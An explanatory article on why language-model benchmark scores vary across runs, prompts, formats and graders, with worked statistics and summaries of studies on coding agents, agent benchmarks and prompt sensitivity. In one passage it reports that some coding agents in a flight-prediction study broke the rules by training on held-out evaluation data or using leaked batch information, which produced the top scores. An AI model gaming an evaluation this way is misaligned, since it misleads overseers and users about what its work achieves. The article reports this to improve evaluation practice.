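# Standardising prompts in language-model benchmarks: run-to-run variance, prompt optimisation, and how many prompts and seeds a fair comparison needs

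## What a benchmark score consists of and why it changes

A benchmark for language models is a fixed collection of tasks, such as exam questions, software bugs to repair or games to play, with a rule for grading what a model does with them. A benchmark score is usually the average grade over the tasks, and people use these scores to rank models. Whoever runs a benchmark has to turn each task into text, and how they do this can change the score. Chance can also change it, because the same model may answer the same text differently the second time. Benchmark designers try to control this variation by standardising the prompt, which is all the text a model receives before it answers. Some now leave the wording to a program that searches for a version that scores well. Whether these methods make scores comparable depends on where the variation comes from.

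### One question, from dataset to score

A harness is the software that builds a benchmark's prompts, sends them to the model and collects its responses. One widely used open-source example is lm-evaluation-harness. Its *Concepts & Architecture* describes how it handles a single question, starting from one row of a dataset, which holds the question, answer options and the correct answer. A prompt template, a fixed text with slots, turns the row into a prompt. The example question in its *Prompt Formats* is "What is the capital of France?" The standard multiple-choice template puts "Question:" before the question, lists Berlin, Madrid, Paris and London on separate lines labelled A to D, and ends with "Answer:".

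A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. With the standard template, the harness compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options and takes the most likely one as its answer, so the model doesn't write any text. A second template includes an instruction to write a reply that ends with "The best answer is" and a letter, which the harness extracts with a filter, a small text-searching rule. A third omits the letters, and the harness compares the probabilities of the city names instead. A fourth includes an instruction to reason step by step before answering. With every template, a scorer gives the answer 1 if it matches the correct one and 0 if it doesn't. If the harness has run the same question several times, it combines the repeats into one grade, for instance by majority vote. It then averages the grades over all questions.

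### A game, turn by turn

An agent is a language model that acts over many turns and sees the result of each action before choosing the next. *lmgame-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of six video games, includes the puzzle 2048. The player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid, and two equal tiles that collide merge into one of double the value. A run here means one complete game. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls a single attempt like this a "trial".

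At every turn the harness builds a new prompt from a template that contains the rules, some advice on strategy, the required answer format and two slots. One slot holds the current board, converted into text. The other holds the action history, which lists the board, move and reward for each of the last few turns. A separate model can add a short reflection on earlier mistakes. The agent has to reply with a line that starts "thought:" and a line that starts "move:", followed by up, down, left or right. The harness passes the move to the game, which slides the tiles and drops a new 2 or 4 into a random empty cell. This cycle repeats until no legal move remains, and the score is the total number of points collected.

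This loop makes agents harder to standardise than question-answering. An odd word in an exam answer affects at most one question, but a different move on turn five of a game changes the board, the history and therefore every later prompt. Two runs of the same agent soon receive different text even with an unchanged template, so "the same prompt" can only mean the same template and the same rules for filling its slots.

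### Where the variation comes from

Wording is the most obvious source of changes in a score. *lmgame-Bench* contains two hand-written templates for 2048. One gives the goal as reaching the highest possible tile, the other as choosing moves that maximise the score, and both then describe the same game. Layout can also change while the words stay the same. In lm-evaluation-harness, a one-line setting replaces the labels A, B, C, D with 1, 2, 3, 4, and another turns "Question:" into "Q:".

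Many prompts also include a few solved examples before the real question, which is called few-shot prompting. A short example in AISBench's *Prompt Template* consists of an instruction to solve the questions, then 1+1 and 3+9 with their answers, and finally 5+6 with the answer left blank. Reordering or replacing the solved sums changes the prompt but not the test question. For an agent, the prompt also includes the action history, and someone has to design how it is presented. A harness that shows the last five moves gives the model a different prompt from one that shows the last twenty.

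Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, requires reworded variants of a prompt to keep the same task, inserted content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method. A variant that leaves out the instruction to answer with a letter fails this requirement, as does one that switches from a bare answer to step-by-step reasoning. The four templates for the capital of France are therefore not four wordings of one test.

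The next source is random sampling. When a model writes, software draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely token. Suppose that after "move:" a model gives left a probability of 0.6, down 0.3 and up 0.1. At temperature 1, the software draws with those probabilities. At any other temperature T, it first raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add to one. At temperature 0.5, the probabilities become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and as the temperature approaches zero, the probability of left approaches one.

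Lowering the temperature reduces variation between runs, but it can also change the expected score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against it unless the evaluator wants to study the model at low temperature. Miller's example is a true/false test on which the model's chance of answering correctly, at temperature 1, is spread evenly between one third and one across the questions, so the expected score is two thirds. At temperature zero, the model always correctly answers the questions where that chance was above one half and always misses those where it was below. This raises the same model's expected score by about eight points, to three quarters.

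Even temperature zero does not guarantee identical output. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. In double-precision arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001 if the first two numbers are added first, and 0.6 if the last two are. A server may add numbers in a different order when it processes a request alongside a different batch of other requests, which can change which of two almost tied tokens scores higher.

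Some variation comes from the environment or the grader rather than the model. In 2048, a new tile can randomly land in a harmless corner or in the one cell that blocks a merge. A grading filter that searches for "The best answer is C" gives no credit to a correct reply that ends "so it must be Paris". For open-ended answers, the grader is often another language model with its own prompt and sampling.

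Finally, a benchmark contains only some of the tasks its designers could have chosen. A geography test heavy on European capitals, for example, may overstate the ability of a model that is weak on African ones. In *New Report* (2026), the US standards agency NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because estimates of generalized accuracy include the added uncertainty from the choice of questions.

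### Standard deviation and standard error

If an agent plays a game three times and scores 60, 66 and 72, its mean score is 66. The standard deviation is the typical distance of a single run from the mean. Here the distances are −6, 0 and 6, and their squares add up to 72. Dividing 72 by the number of runs minus one gives 36, and the square root of 36 gives a standard deviation of 6.

The standard error measures the uncertainty of the mean. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of independent runs, here 6/√3, or about 3.5. If the agent's scores varied as much over twelve games, the standard deviation would still be about 6, but the standard error would fall to about 1.7.

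The same three games can thus be reported as "66 ± 6" or "66 ± 3.5", and the ± sign does not show whether the author means the standard deviation or the standard error. The conference checklist reprinted in *AHELM* (2025), a paper on testing audio-language models, asks authors to specify which they report. Neither number is a 95% confidence interval, which is a range computed by a method that captures the true mean in 95% of repetitions. With many observations, that range is the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. With three runs, and assuming roughly bell-shaped scores, the multiplier is 4.3, so the interval runs from about 51 to 81.

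Ten answers to each of 100 questions are not 1,000 independent observations, so Miller recommends averaging the ten answers to each question and computing the standard error from the 100 averages. This standard error reflects both the choice of questions and the randomness of the answers. One computed from repeated runs on a fixed set of questions reflects only the variation between runs and can be much smaller.

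### A simple model of a score

With the tasks, the grader and the temperature setting held fixed, a score is a sum of four parts:

score = model's mean + prompt effect + prompt-model interaction + run noise

The model's mean is the average score it would get over all reasonable prompts for the task and endless runs. The prompt effect is how much a prompt raises or lowers every model's score alike. The prompt-model interaction is the further amount by which that prompt raises or lowers one model's score. Run noise is the variation between runs when nothing has been changed, including sampling, numerical differences and the random tiles in 2048, and it averages to zero. Messing adds terms to this equation for tasks, temperature and grading model, and treats a different harness as a different prompt.

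The sum gives two kinds of variance. Run variance is the variance of the run noise. Prompt variance is the variance of a model's true mean score across prompts. For a single model, prompt variance combines the prompt effect and the interaction, and separating them requires testing several models on several prompts.

An invented example shows why the separation matters. Model A has a mean of 70 and model B a mean of 68. Prompt 1 adds 3 points for everyone and prompt 2 takes 3 away. Prompt 1 also happens to suit B, which gains another 2 points while A loses 2, and under prompt 2 these extra amounts are reversed. Leaving run noise aside, the scores are:

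| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 71 | 69 | 70 |
| Model B | 73 | 63 | 68 |

B leads by 2 points under prompt 1, but A leads by 6 under prompt 2. Standardising helps because giving both models the same prompt cancels the 3 points that a prompt adds or removes for everyone. The interaction between model and prompt remains, and it alone reverses the ranking here.

Repeating prompt 1 would not reveal that it raises model B's score. If single runs have a standard deviation of 6, a hundred runs of model B on prompt 1 give an average close to 73, with a standard error of 0.6, but that average is 5 points above B's mean. All hundred scores include the same 5 points, so the points add nothing to the spread between runs and can't be separated from B's ability without a second prompt. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, accordingly asks for both a fixed,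 published prompt, so that others can reproduce the experiment, and varied wordings, to test whether its conclusion holds.

How strictly to standardise depends partly on the purpose of the evaluation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, says in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that graders and scoring criteria should always be the same for every model. It is more flexible about prompts, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what it could do with a better one.

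When a leaderboard shows model B at 73 and model A at 71, the scores alone don't show why. The gap could reflect ability, a template that suits B, a grader that parses B's answers more easily, a selection of tasks that happens to favour B, or run noise. If each model is run once and the run-to-run standard deviation is 6 points, the difference between two equally good models has a standard deviation of about 8.5 points, so a 2-point lead is not unusual. Run noise is the easiest of these to measure because it only requires running the same model on the same prompt again.

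## Running the same coding agent again with nothing changed

SWE-Bench-Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming tasks. For each task, an agent receives a copy of a software project and a GitHub issue, which is a user's report of a bug or missing feature. The agent edits the code, and automated tests check whether the edit resolves the issue. The score is the percentage of issues resolved. Most published scores come from a single attempt at each task, so Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*) repeated the whole benchmark to measure how much the score varies by chance.

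The researchers tested three models with public weights. Qwen3-32B is a medium-sized general-purpose model, DeepSWE-preview is the same model after further training as a coding agent, and Devstral-2 is a larger model built for coding. Each model worked in two harnesses. The researchers wrote the first, a minimal harness called nano-agent. The second, R2E-Gym, is a fuller harness that DeepSWE-preview's developers had used to train it. The researchers ran each model in each harness at the model's recommended temperature and again at temperature zero, which makes twelve configurations. They ran each configuration ten times on 500 tasks, changing nothing between runs, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

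### How far the scores moved

The table gives the mean percentage of issues resolved over ten runs, followed by the standard deviation of a single run.

| Model and harness | Recommended temperature | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
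| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The gap between the best and worst of the ten runs was 2.2 points in the steadiest configuration and 6.0 in the least steady. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym, for instance, scored between 21.4% and 26.4% at its recommended temperature. The standard deviation, which was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, is better for comparing studies because the range can grow but not shrink as runs are added.

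With the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 2.1 points. Two runs of the same agent will differ by at least 2 points about a third of the time, and by at least 3 points about one time in six. Bjarnason and colleagues point out that many papers report improvements of this size from single runs. One run of each setup is enough to detect larger differences, such as Devstral-2 resolving 63.5% of the issues in nano-agent but 34.9% in R2E-Gym.

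*CausalOdyssey* (Chen, 2026) gives an example of how run-to-run noise can look like a finding. In Chen's system, a language model reorders a list of rare diseases that a patient might have, and further model calls then comment on the result. Chen removed these later steps one at a time to see what they contributed, and ran the system again on 624 patients. The later steps can't affect the order of the list, but the share of patients with the right disease in first place still moved by up to 2.4 points, because the reordering model was running at temperature 0.3 and produced a new sample. The largest change could have been mistaken for evidence that deleting the step that writes the summary improves diagnosis.

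Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the coding agents' run-to-run variation. The standard deviation stayed the same for DeepSWE-preview in both harnesses and rose in the other four comparisons. A standard deviation estimated from ten runs has a standard error of roughly a quarter of its value, so the rises may be chance, but the table gives no evidence of a reduction. Temperature zero also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points in nano-agent and 15 in R2E-Gym, while Devstral-2's score barely changed. In Miller's true/false example, temperature zero raised the expected score, so the direction of the effect depends on the model and the test.

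### Why temperature zero is not deterministic

The same prompt often produces different text at temperature zero, even though the software always picks the most probable next token. The AI company Thinking Machines explained why in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025).

A model computes each token's score from very long sums, and rounding makes the result depend on the order of the additions. For example, a computer can get slightly different results for (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). The order used for any one prompt depends on how many people are using the server at that moment, because the server handles requests that arrive together as one batch. With a large batch, each core of the graphics processor can add up one sum from start to finish. With a small batch, some cores would stand idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and adds the partial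 results at the end. Many engineers assume that the order varies because the cores finish unpredictably, but when Thinking Machines multiplied the same two large matrices a thousand times, every result was identical to the last bit.

The resulting differences are tiny, so they matter only when two tokens have nearly equal probabilities. Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then diverged on Feynman's place of birth, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

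Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, found that the number and version of the graphics processors also change the responses. The problem was worst in models that reason at length before answering. In these models, a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of reasoning and a different answer.

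Thinking Machines fixed the batching problem by rewriting the operations so that they add in the same order at every batch size, and all 1,000 answers about Feynman came out identical. The fix made inference slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. An evaluator who runs a model this way can reproduce a score exactly, as long as the tools and the environment also behave the same. But the score would be no more representative of the agent, because it would still record only one of the many paths the agent might have taken through each task, and an extra space in the prompt could be enough to change that path. Reruns would show a standard deviation of zero even though this uncertainty remained.

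### From one word to a failed task

A small difference can grow much more in a coding agent's run than in a short biography. The harness adds everything the model writes to the prompt for the next step, so once two attempts differ by a single token, the probabilities of all later tokens differ slightly too. Eventually the model calls a different tool, or the same tool with different arguments, and gets back different information.

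Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of attempts at the same task to find the first token where they differed. The median split came within the first 1% of the attempt. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, it came at token 5 at temperature 1 and at token 56 at temperature zero. For Qwen3-32B, it came at tokens 9 and 32. Temperature zero delays the split by a few dozen tokens, which helps little because nearly all of the attempt's steps are still to come.

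One of their examples comes from Django, a Python framework for building websites. Django has a class called Paginator that divides a long list into pages, and the task was to add a method that lets programmers loop over those pages directly. Two attempts by Qwen3-32B at temperature zero began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. At token 94, one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first agent correctly guessed the path of the relevant file and searched only inside it, but it inserted the new method where it broke Python's syntax, and it failed. The second searched the whole directory around the file, looked more carefully at how the code was organised, found the right place for the method and passed.

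This example shows how two runs can end differently, but not how often a single word decides the outcome. The researchers picked one pair, and both agents made many more choices after token 94. Measuring the word's effect would require many continuations from each of the two openings. The researchers also expect longer tasks to vary more from run to run, because early differences have more steps to build up. That is plausible, but they report no comparison of short and long tasks.

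### Solved once or solved every time

An agent resolves some issues on every attempt and others on none, whatever words its output starts with. The noise in its score comes from the issues it resolves only some of the time, and two measures give a rough idea of how many of these there are.

The plain score, pass@1, is the probability of solving a task in one attempt, averaged over the tasks. The probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is pass@k, and the probability that all k succeed is pass^k. To estimate them, an evaluator makes m attempts at every task and counts the successes, c, for each one. Then:

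pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(m, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a, and it is zero if b is larger than a. Both fractions are out of all possible choices of k attempts from the m that the evaluator made. The first formula subtracts the fraction of choices that contain only failures, and the second gives the fraction that contain only successes. With k = 1, both formulas reduce to c/m.

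Suppose an agent solves a task in 4 of 10 attempts. Of the 45 possible pairs of attempts, 15 contain two failures, so pass@2 is 30/45, or 0.67. Six pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 6/45, or 0.13. Squaring the observed success rate of 0.4 gives 0.16, and this method overestimates pass^2 on average. If the true success rate is p, the expected value of the squared observed rate is p² + p(1 − p)/m, where m is the number of attempts.

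DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, at its recommended temperature, had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. In five attempts, the agent would be expected to solve 15.5% of the tasks every time, 37.4% at least once but not always, and 47.1% never. These results lie between two extremes. If the agent had a 34.4% chance of solving each task, pass@5 would be 88% and pass^5 would be 0.5%. If it always solved some tasks and never solved the rest, all three figures would be 34.4%.

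Devstral-2 in nano-agent had a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%, leaving 27.1% of tasks with mixed results. Bjarnason and colleagues take this as a sign that stronger models are more consistent. However, Devstral-2 also had the largest gain from pass@1 to pass@5 in their data, 24.9 points, when run in R2E-Gym at temperature zero. Consistency seems to depend on the combination of model and harness.

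### Why some benchmarks are noisier than others

On a task that an agent solves with probability p, the variance of a single pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p). This is largest when p is one half, and zero when the agent always or never succeeds. If a benchmark has N tasks and the agent attempts them independently, then:

run variance = average of p(1 − p) over the tasks / N

Noise therefore depends on the number of tasks and on how many of them the agent solves in some runs but not others. If DeepSWE-preview had a 34.4% chance of solving each of 500 tasks, its score would have a standard deviation of 2.1 points. The measured standard deviation was 1.5 points, because many tasks were too easy or too hard for chance to matter. For an agent that solves 98% of tasks, the standard deviation can be at most about 0.6 points on 500 tasks and 2.6 points on 30.

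Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, use the intraclass correlation (ICC) to describe how much of the variation in results comes from differences between tasks and how much from chance. Psychologists and medical researchers use the ICC to check whether repeated measurements agree.

ICC = variance between questions / (variance between questions + variance within questions)

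The variance between questions measures how much the agent's success rate differs from one question to another. The variance within questions measures how much its results differ between attempts at the same question. The ICC is 1 if the agent always gets the same result on a given question, and 0 if it has the same chance of success on every question.

Agents attempted each question 64 times on two benchmarks: GAIA, which tests reasoning and tool use at three levels of difficulty, and a sample of 50 questions from FRAMES, which requires agents to combine facts from several documents. On the hardest level of GAIA, the intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.30 for GPT-4o with web search and 0.63 for GPT-5 with web search. On FRAMES, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.74 across eight model set-ups. Estimates from a few attempts are too high because chance still has a large effect on each question's success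 rate, and the formula counts this chance variation as a difference between questions. With two attempts per question, the estimate for GPT-4o on the hardest level of GAIA would have been 0.43 instead of 0.30.

Mustahsan and colleagues advise anyone who replaces one agent with another inside a larger system to trust a gain in accuracy only if the ICC also rises. Predictability is useful in such a system, but the ICC is a poor guide to whether the gain is real. On 50 FRAMES questions, GPT-5 with web search scored 77.3% and GPT-4o with web search scored 63.5%, although GPT-5 had the lower ICC (0.50 against 0.74). With 64 attempts per question, the reported variances imply a standard error from run noise of only about half a point for each model, which is too small to explain GPT-5's lead of about 14 points on those questions.

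A model with a higher ICC can still have a less steady score. On the hardest level of GAIA, GPT-5 had twice the ICC of GPT-4o, but the same variances imply a standard deviation of about 6 points for a single run of GPT-5 and 4 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o solved only 6.6% of the questions, so its score had little room to vary. Both standard deviations are far higher than those for SWE-Bench-Verified, mostly because this level of GAIA has only 26 questions. If SWE-Bench-Verified had 26 tasks of the same mixture instead of 500, a standard deviation of 1.5 points would become 6.6. The time limit on GAIA and FRAMES may also have added noise, since any attempt that took longer than 120 seconds counted as wrong, even if a slow website caused the delay.

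A team that wants an agent for one particular job effectively has a benchmark with a single task, so it can't average results across tasks. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) studied this case in *Identical Runs, Different Results*. They gave agents a working program that predicts which US flights will leave late and asked them to improve it. They then tested each resulting program on a million flights the agents had never seen, measuring its AUC, which is the probability that it ranks a late flight as more likely to be late than a punctual one. The original program scored 0.7148.

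Each of the six combinations of three harnesses and two models ran 52 times. Their average scores ranged from 0.7361 to 0.7456, a spread of 0.0095, which is smaller than the median standard deviation between runs of the same combination (0.0107). In comparisons of two harnesses on the same model, using the average of three runs of each, the weaker harness scored higher in 28 to 44% of all possible draws. Differences can still exist. In a further experiment, a larger model raised the average by 0.0091, about seven standard errors, yet when single runs of each model were compared, the smaller one scored higher 28% of the time.

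In 10 of the 312 runs, the agent broke the rules by either training its program on data reserved for evaluation or using information from the other flights in the batch it was predicting. These runs include the seven highest scores. The figures above exclude them, and including them would raise the median standard deviation to 0.0133. An average over all runs would mix legitimate work with cheating, and a single run might be one of the ten.

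For someone who needs only one good program, the variation can be useful. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that making three attempts, rejecting any that broke the rules and keeping the best of the rest raised the median score from 0.7412 to 0.7493. They could do this because they had separate data for choosing the best program. Similarly, a high pass@5 helps users only if they can tell which attempts succeeded.

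### Noise from the grader

In the flight experiment, grading added almost nothing to the spread between runs, because scoring a program on a million flights had a standard error of about 0.0005, a twentieth of that spread. When a language model does the grading, its randomness can matter more. Mustahsan and colleagues used a language model as a judge without checking whether it would give the same verdict twice, so their variance within questions includes any inconsistency in its grading.

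Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *MM-ToolSandBox*, tried to measure the two kinds of noise separately. Their benchmark has 258 scenarios in which an agent helps a simulated user with tasks that involve pictures, such as ordering products from photographs. A judge model reads the whole conversation and passes the agent only if it meets five criteria. The researchers ran the benchmark three times for two models and got standard deviations of 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6. When they instead had the judge grade the same recorded conversations three times, the standard deviations were 0.95 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.79 for Kimi 2.6.

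Each new run also needs a new judgement, so the noise of complete runs should include the judge's noise. For Kimi 2.6, the estimate of the judge's noise is larger than the estimate of the total, which must be an estimation error. Three repetitions are too few to estimate noise reliably. If scores roughly follow a normal distribution, a standard deviation of 1.21 from three runs is compatible with a true value from 0.6 to 7.6. The results still suggest that the judge's noise is not negligible compared with the agent's.

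Ma and colleagues report that neither kind of rerun changed the order of the two models. That is weak evidence that rankings are stable, because the two models tie at 41.5% in the benchmark's main results and GPT-5.4 led by an average of only 1.3 points when the judging was repeated. Noise of about a point matters little for the wider comparison, in which twelve models range from 11.6% to 48.8%.

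Replacing the judge changed scores more than rerunning it did. Kimi 2.6 scored 41.5% with the standard judge, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and about 50 to 51% with either of two others. The models' ranking stayed almost the same, but one replacement, a Qwen model, scored Qwen agents 6.8 points higher than the other replacement did, and the remaining agents only 1.3 points higher. Rerunning one judge cannot show that it favours some models, just as rerunning one prompt cannot show which models it suits.

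## Rewording and reformatting the questions of a benchmark

To find out which models a prompt suits, researchers keep the tasks the same, change how the prompt presents them, and score the models again. They began with single questions, which are easier to standardise than games. Qin, Wang and colleagues, in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, give an example in which two prompts differ only in the capital letters of their labels:

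| First format | Second format |
|---|---|
| Which one of these animals does NOT lay eggs | Which one of these animals does NOT lay eggs |
| Answers: | ANSWERS: |
| A. chickens | A. chickens |
| B. dogs | B. dogs |
| C. frogs | C. frogs |
| D. turtles | D. turtles |
| Answer: | ANSWER: |

The language model in their example correctly chose B with the first format and wrongly chose A with the second. One flipped answer doesn't mean a benchmark score will change, because other answers may flip in the opposite direction.

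### The gap between the best and worst format

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, measured how much such changes move overall scores. They wrote a grammar, a set of rules for generating formats. Each format consists of fields, and each field has a label such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for text. The rules can change the separators, the spacing and punctuation between fields, the case of the labels, and the numbering of answer options, but not the words of the labels. "Passage:" and "Answer:" can therefore become "PASSAGE -" and "ANSWER -", but not "Text:" and "Reply:". Separators that match in the original format have to change together, so that the result looks like something a person might write.

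The spread of a task is the accuracy with the best format minus the accuracy with the worst. Testing hundreds of formats on every question would take a lot of compute, so the researchers built FormatSpread, a search tool that runs most of its tests on the formats that could still be the best or the worst. It uses a method called Thompson sampling. For each format, it keeps a probability distribution over the accuracy. After s correct and f wrong answers, this is a Beta distribution with parameters α + s and β + f, where α and β express a starting guess based on the original format's accuracy. In each round, the tool draws one random value from every distribution, tests the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new questions and updates that format's distribution. Halfway through its tests, it switches to the format with the lowest draw, to find the worst one. With 320 formats and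 51,200 single-question tests, it estimated the spread to within 1 point, compared with 4 points when the researchers divided the tests equally among the formats.

The researchers used 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with one or five solved examples in each prompt. With only ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points. With 320 formats, it was 17.1 points for LLaMA-2-70B and 6.4 for GPT-3.5, although the researchers scored the two models differently. The largest spread was 87.6 points, for LLaMA-2-70B on one task. A spread is the gap between the highest and lowest scores and tends to grow as more formats are tried, so the medians are a better guide to what an evaluator risks by choosing a format arbitrarily.

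No format was good for every model. When one format beat another on LLaMA-2-7B, it also did so on LLaMA-2-13B in 57% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Two other pairs of models agreed in 56% and 61% of cases. Formatting could also reverse a comparison between models. If either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points with one format, there was a 14% chance that the other led by at least 2 points with a different format. In 76% of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant on 1,000 questions, so most of the reversals are unlikely to be due to the random selection of questions.

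### Hundreds of ways to give the same instruction

In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) reworded the instructions. They had GPT-3.5 write paraphrases for 25 tasks and removed the faulty ones by hand, which left roughly 175 to 240 per task. For 14 more tasks, they used small sets of instructions that other researchers had written. They tested each instruction on 100 examples of its task with up to 16 open models, and ran a smaller study of four OpenAI models.

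To measure whether the instructions ranked the models in the same order, they used Kendall's W:

W = 12 × sum of (Rᵢ − R̄)² / (m²(n³ − n))

Here m is the number of instructions, n is the number of models ranked with each instruction, Rᵢ is the sum of model i's ranks, and R̄ is the average of these sums. If every instruction gives the same ranking, the sums differ as much as possible and W is 1. If the rankings are unrelated, the sums are similar and W is close to 0. W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on ten simple language tasks from the LMentry benchmark, and from 0.63 to 0.87 on 15 harder tasks from BIG-bench Hard. On one of the harder tasks, the model T0pp ranked first of eleven with one instruction and ninth with another, though the researchers chose this pair of instructions because their rankings disagreed the most.

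Some of the LMentry instructions ask for a word that "excludes" a given letter. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered the accuracy of Flan-T5-large by an average of 28 points and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46. This is a prompt-model interaction, meaning that the effect of the wording depends on the model. The accuracies in the published examples are all multiples of 1/26, so each instruction probably had only 26 test items, one for each letter of the alphabet. An accuracy near 50% would then have a standard error of about 10 points. That noise makes the exact gains and losses unreliable, but it is too small to explain swings of 40 to 60 points in individual examples.

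A ranking also depends on how the evaluator combines the scores from different prompts. When Mizrahi and colleagues scored each model by its best instruction on a rhyming task, Falcon-7B and Vicuna-13B tied for first with 74% accuracy. Their average accuracy over all instructions was only 17% and 15%, respectively. The researchers recommend the best score for a developer who will choose one prompt and keep it, and the average for someone who wants to know how robust a model is.

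### Correct answers that the grader misses

Both studies used strict grading. Sclar and colleagues either checked which option the model assigned the highest probability or required the response to begin with the expected answer. For BIG-bench tasks, Mizrahi and colleagues required the response to match the expected text exactly. Such graders can mark a correct answer wrong when a new prompt changes only the answer's form. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from grading rather than a weakness of the models.

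One of their templates, for example, asks the model to reply "I have chosen option" followed by its choice, so a model that follows the instruction would begin with "I". A harness that only compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token is then comparing four continuations that the model would not write. Grading by word overlap has a similar weakness, since it gives "Fifty years" half credit when the reference answer is "50 years".

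Hua and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three commercial ones, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They used six benchmarks with 12 templates each and ran everything at temperature zero. Where a rule-based grading method existed, they used both that method and a judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The judge received the question, the correct answer and the response, and checked whether the response meant the same thing as the correct answer.

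The table gives the average Spearman correlation between the rankings from each pair of templates. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The first three rows cover the four open models, and the last row covers all seven.

| Benchmark | Rule-based grading | Judge model |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.30 | 0.92 |
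| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Scores also varied less across templates with the judge. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% when the researchers compared option probabilities, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The grading rule for MATH, which simplifies expressions and recognises equivalent ones, already gave scores as stable as the judge's. A grader therefore doesn't have to be a language model, as long as it accepts every correct form of an answer.

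When Hua and colleagues repeated the comparison with an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, grading by meaning reduced the standard deviation from 14 points to 1.8, so the stability is not due to newer models. Three human annotators checked 3,600 answers, and their majority verdicts agreed closely with the judge's (Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement).

The FormatSpread results support the objection. On a stereotype classification task, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6% when Sclar and colleagues compared option probabilities. When they checked how the written response began, the format with colons scored higher, at 61.2% against 33.2%. If removing the colons had made the task easier to understand, accuracy should have risen under both methods. The 78-point gap therefore cannot be read as a difference in ability.

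### What remains after grading by meaning

Even with the judge, the rankings of the four open models on GPQA Diamond agreed only moderately across templates. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so a few changed answers can reorder models with similar scores, and the disagreement need not mean that each template suits different models. Adding the three commercial models raised the correlation to 0.90, probably because models of clearly different ability are easier to rank. The higher figure is therefore little help in comparing two models with similar scores.

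Even when answers are graded by meaning, many are correct with one prompt and wrong with another. The human annotators found that Gemma-2 answered 48% of a sample of 50 GPQA questions correctly with some templates and wrongly with others, compared with 14% on ARC-Challenge. *On the Role of Prompt Multiplicity in LLM Hallucination Evaluation* reports that on some benchmarks, such as the medical test Med-HALT, more than half of the responses switched between correct and incorrect depending on the prompt. Total scores can stay almost constant because gains on some questions offset losses on others.

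When a model gives two options almost equal probability, a new template can change its answer at temperature zero, much as a new random draw would. Such a flip does not show that the wording itself matters. To separate these flips from a real effect of wording, an evaluator would have to sample several answers with each template at a normal temperature and compare the success rates. Random flips are just another source of noise when comparing models, but they matter to a user who relies on one particular answer.

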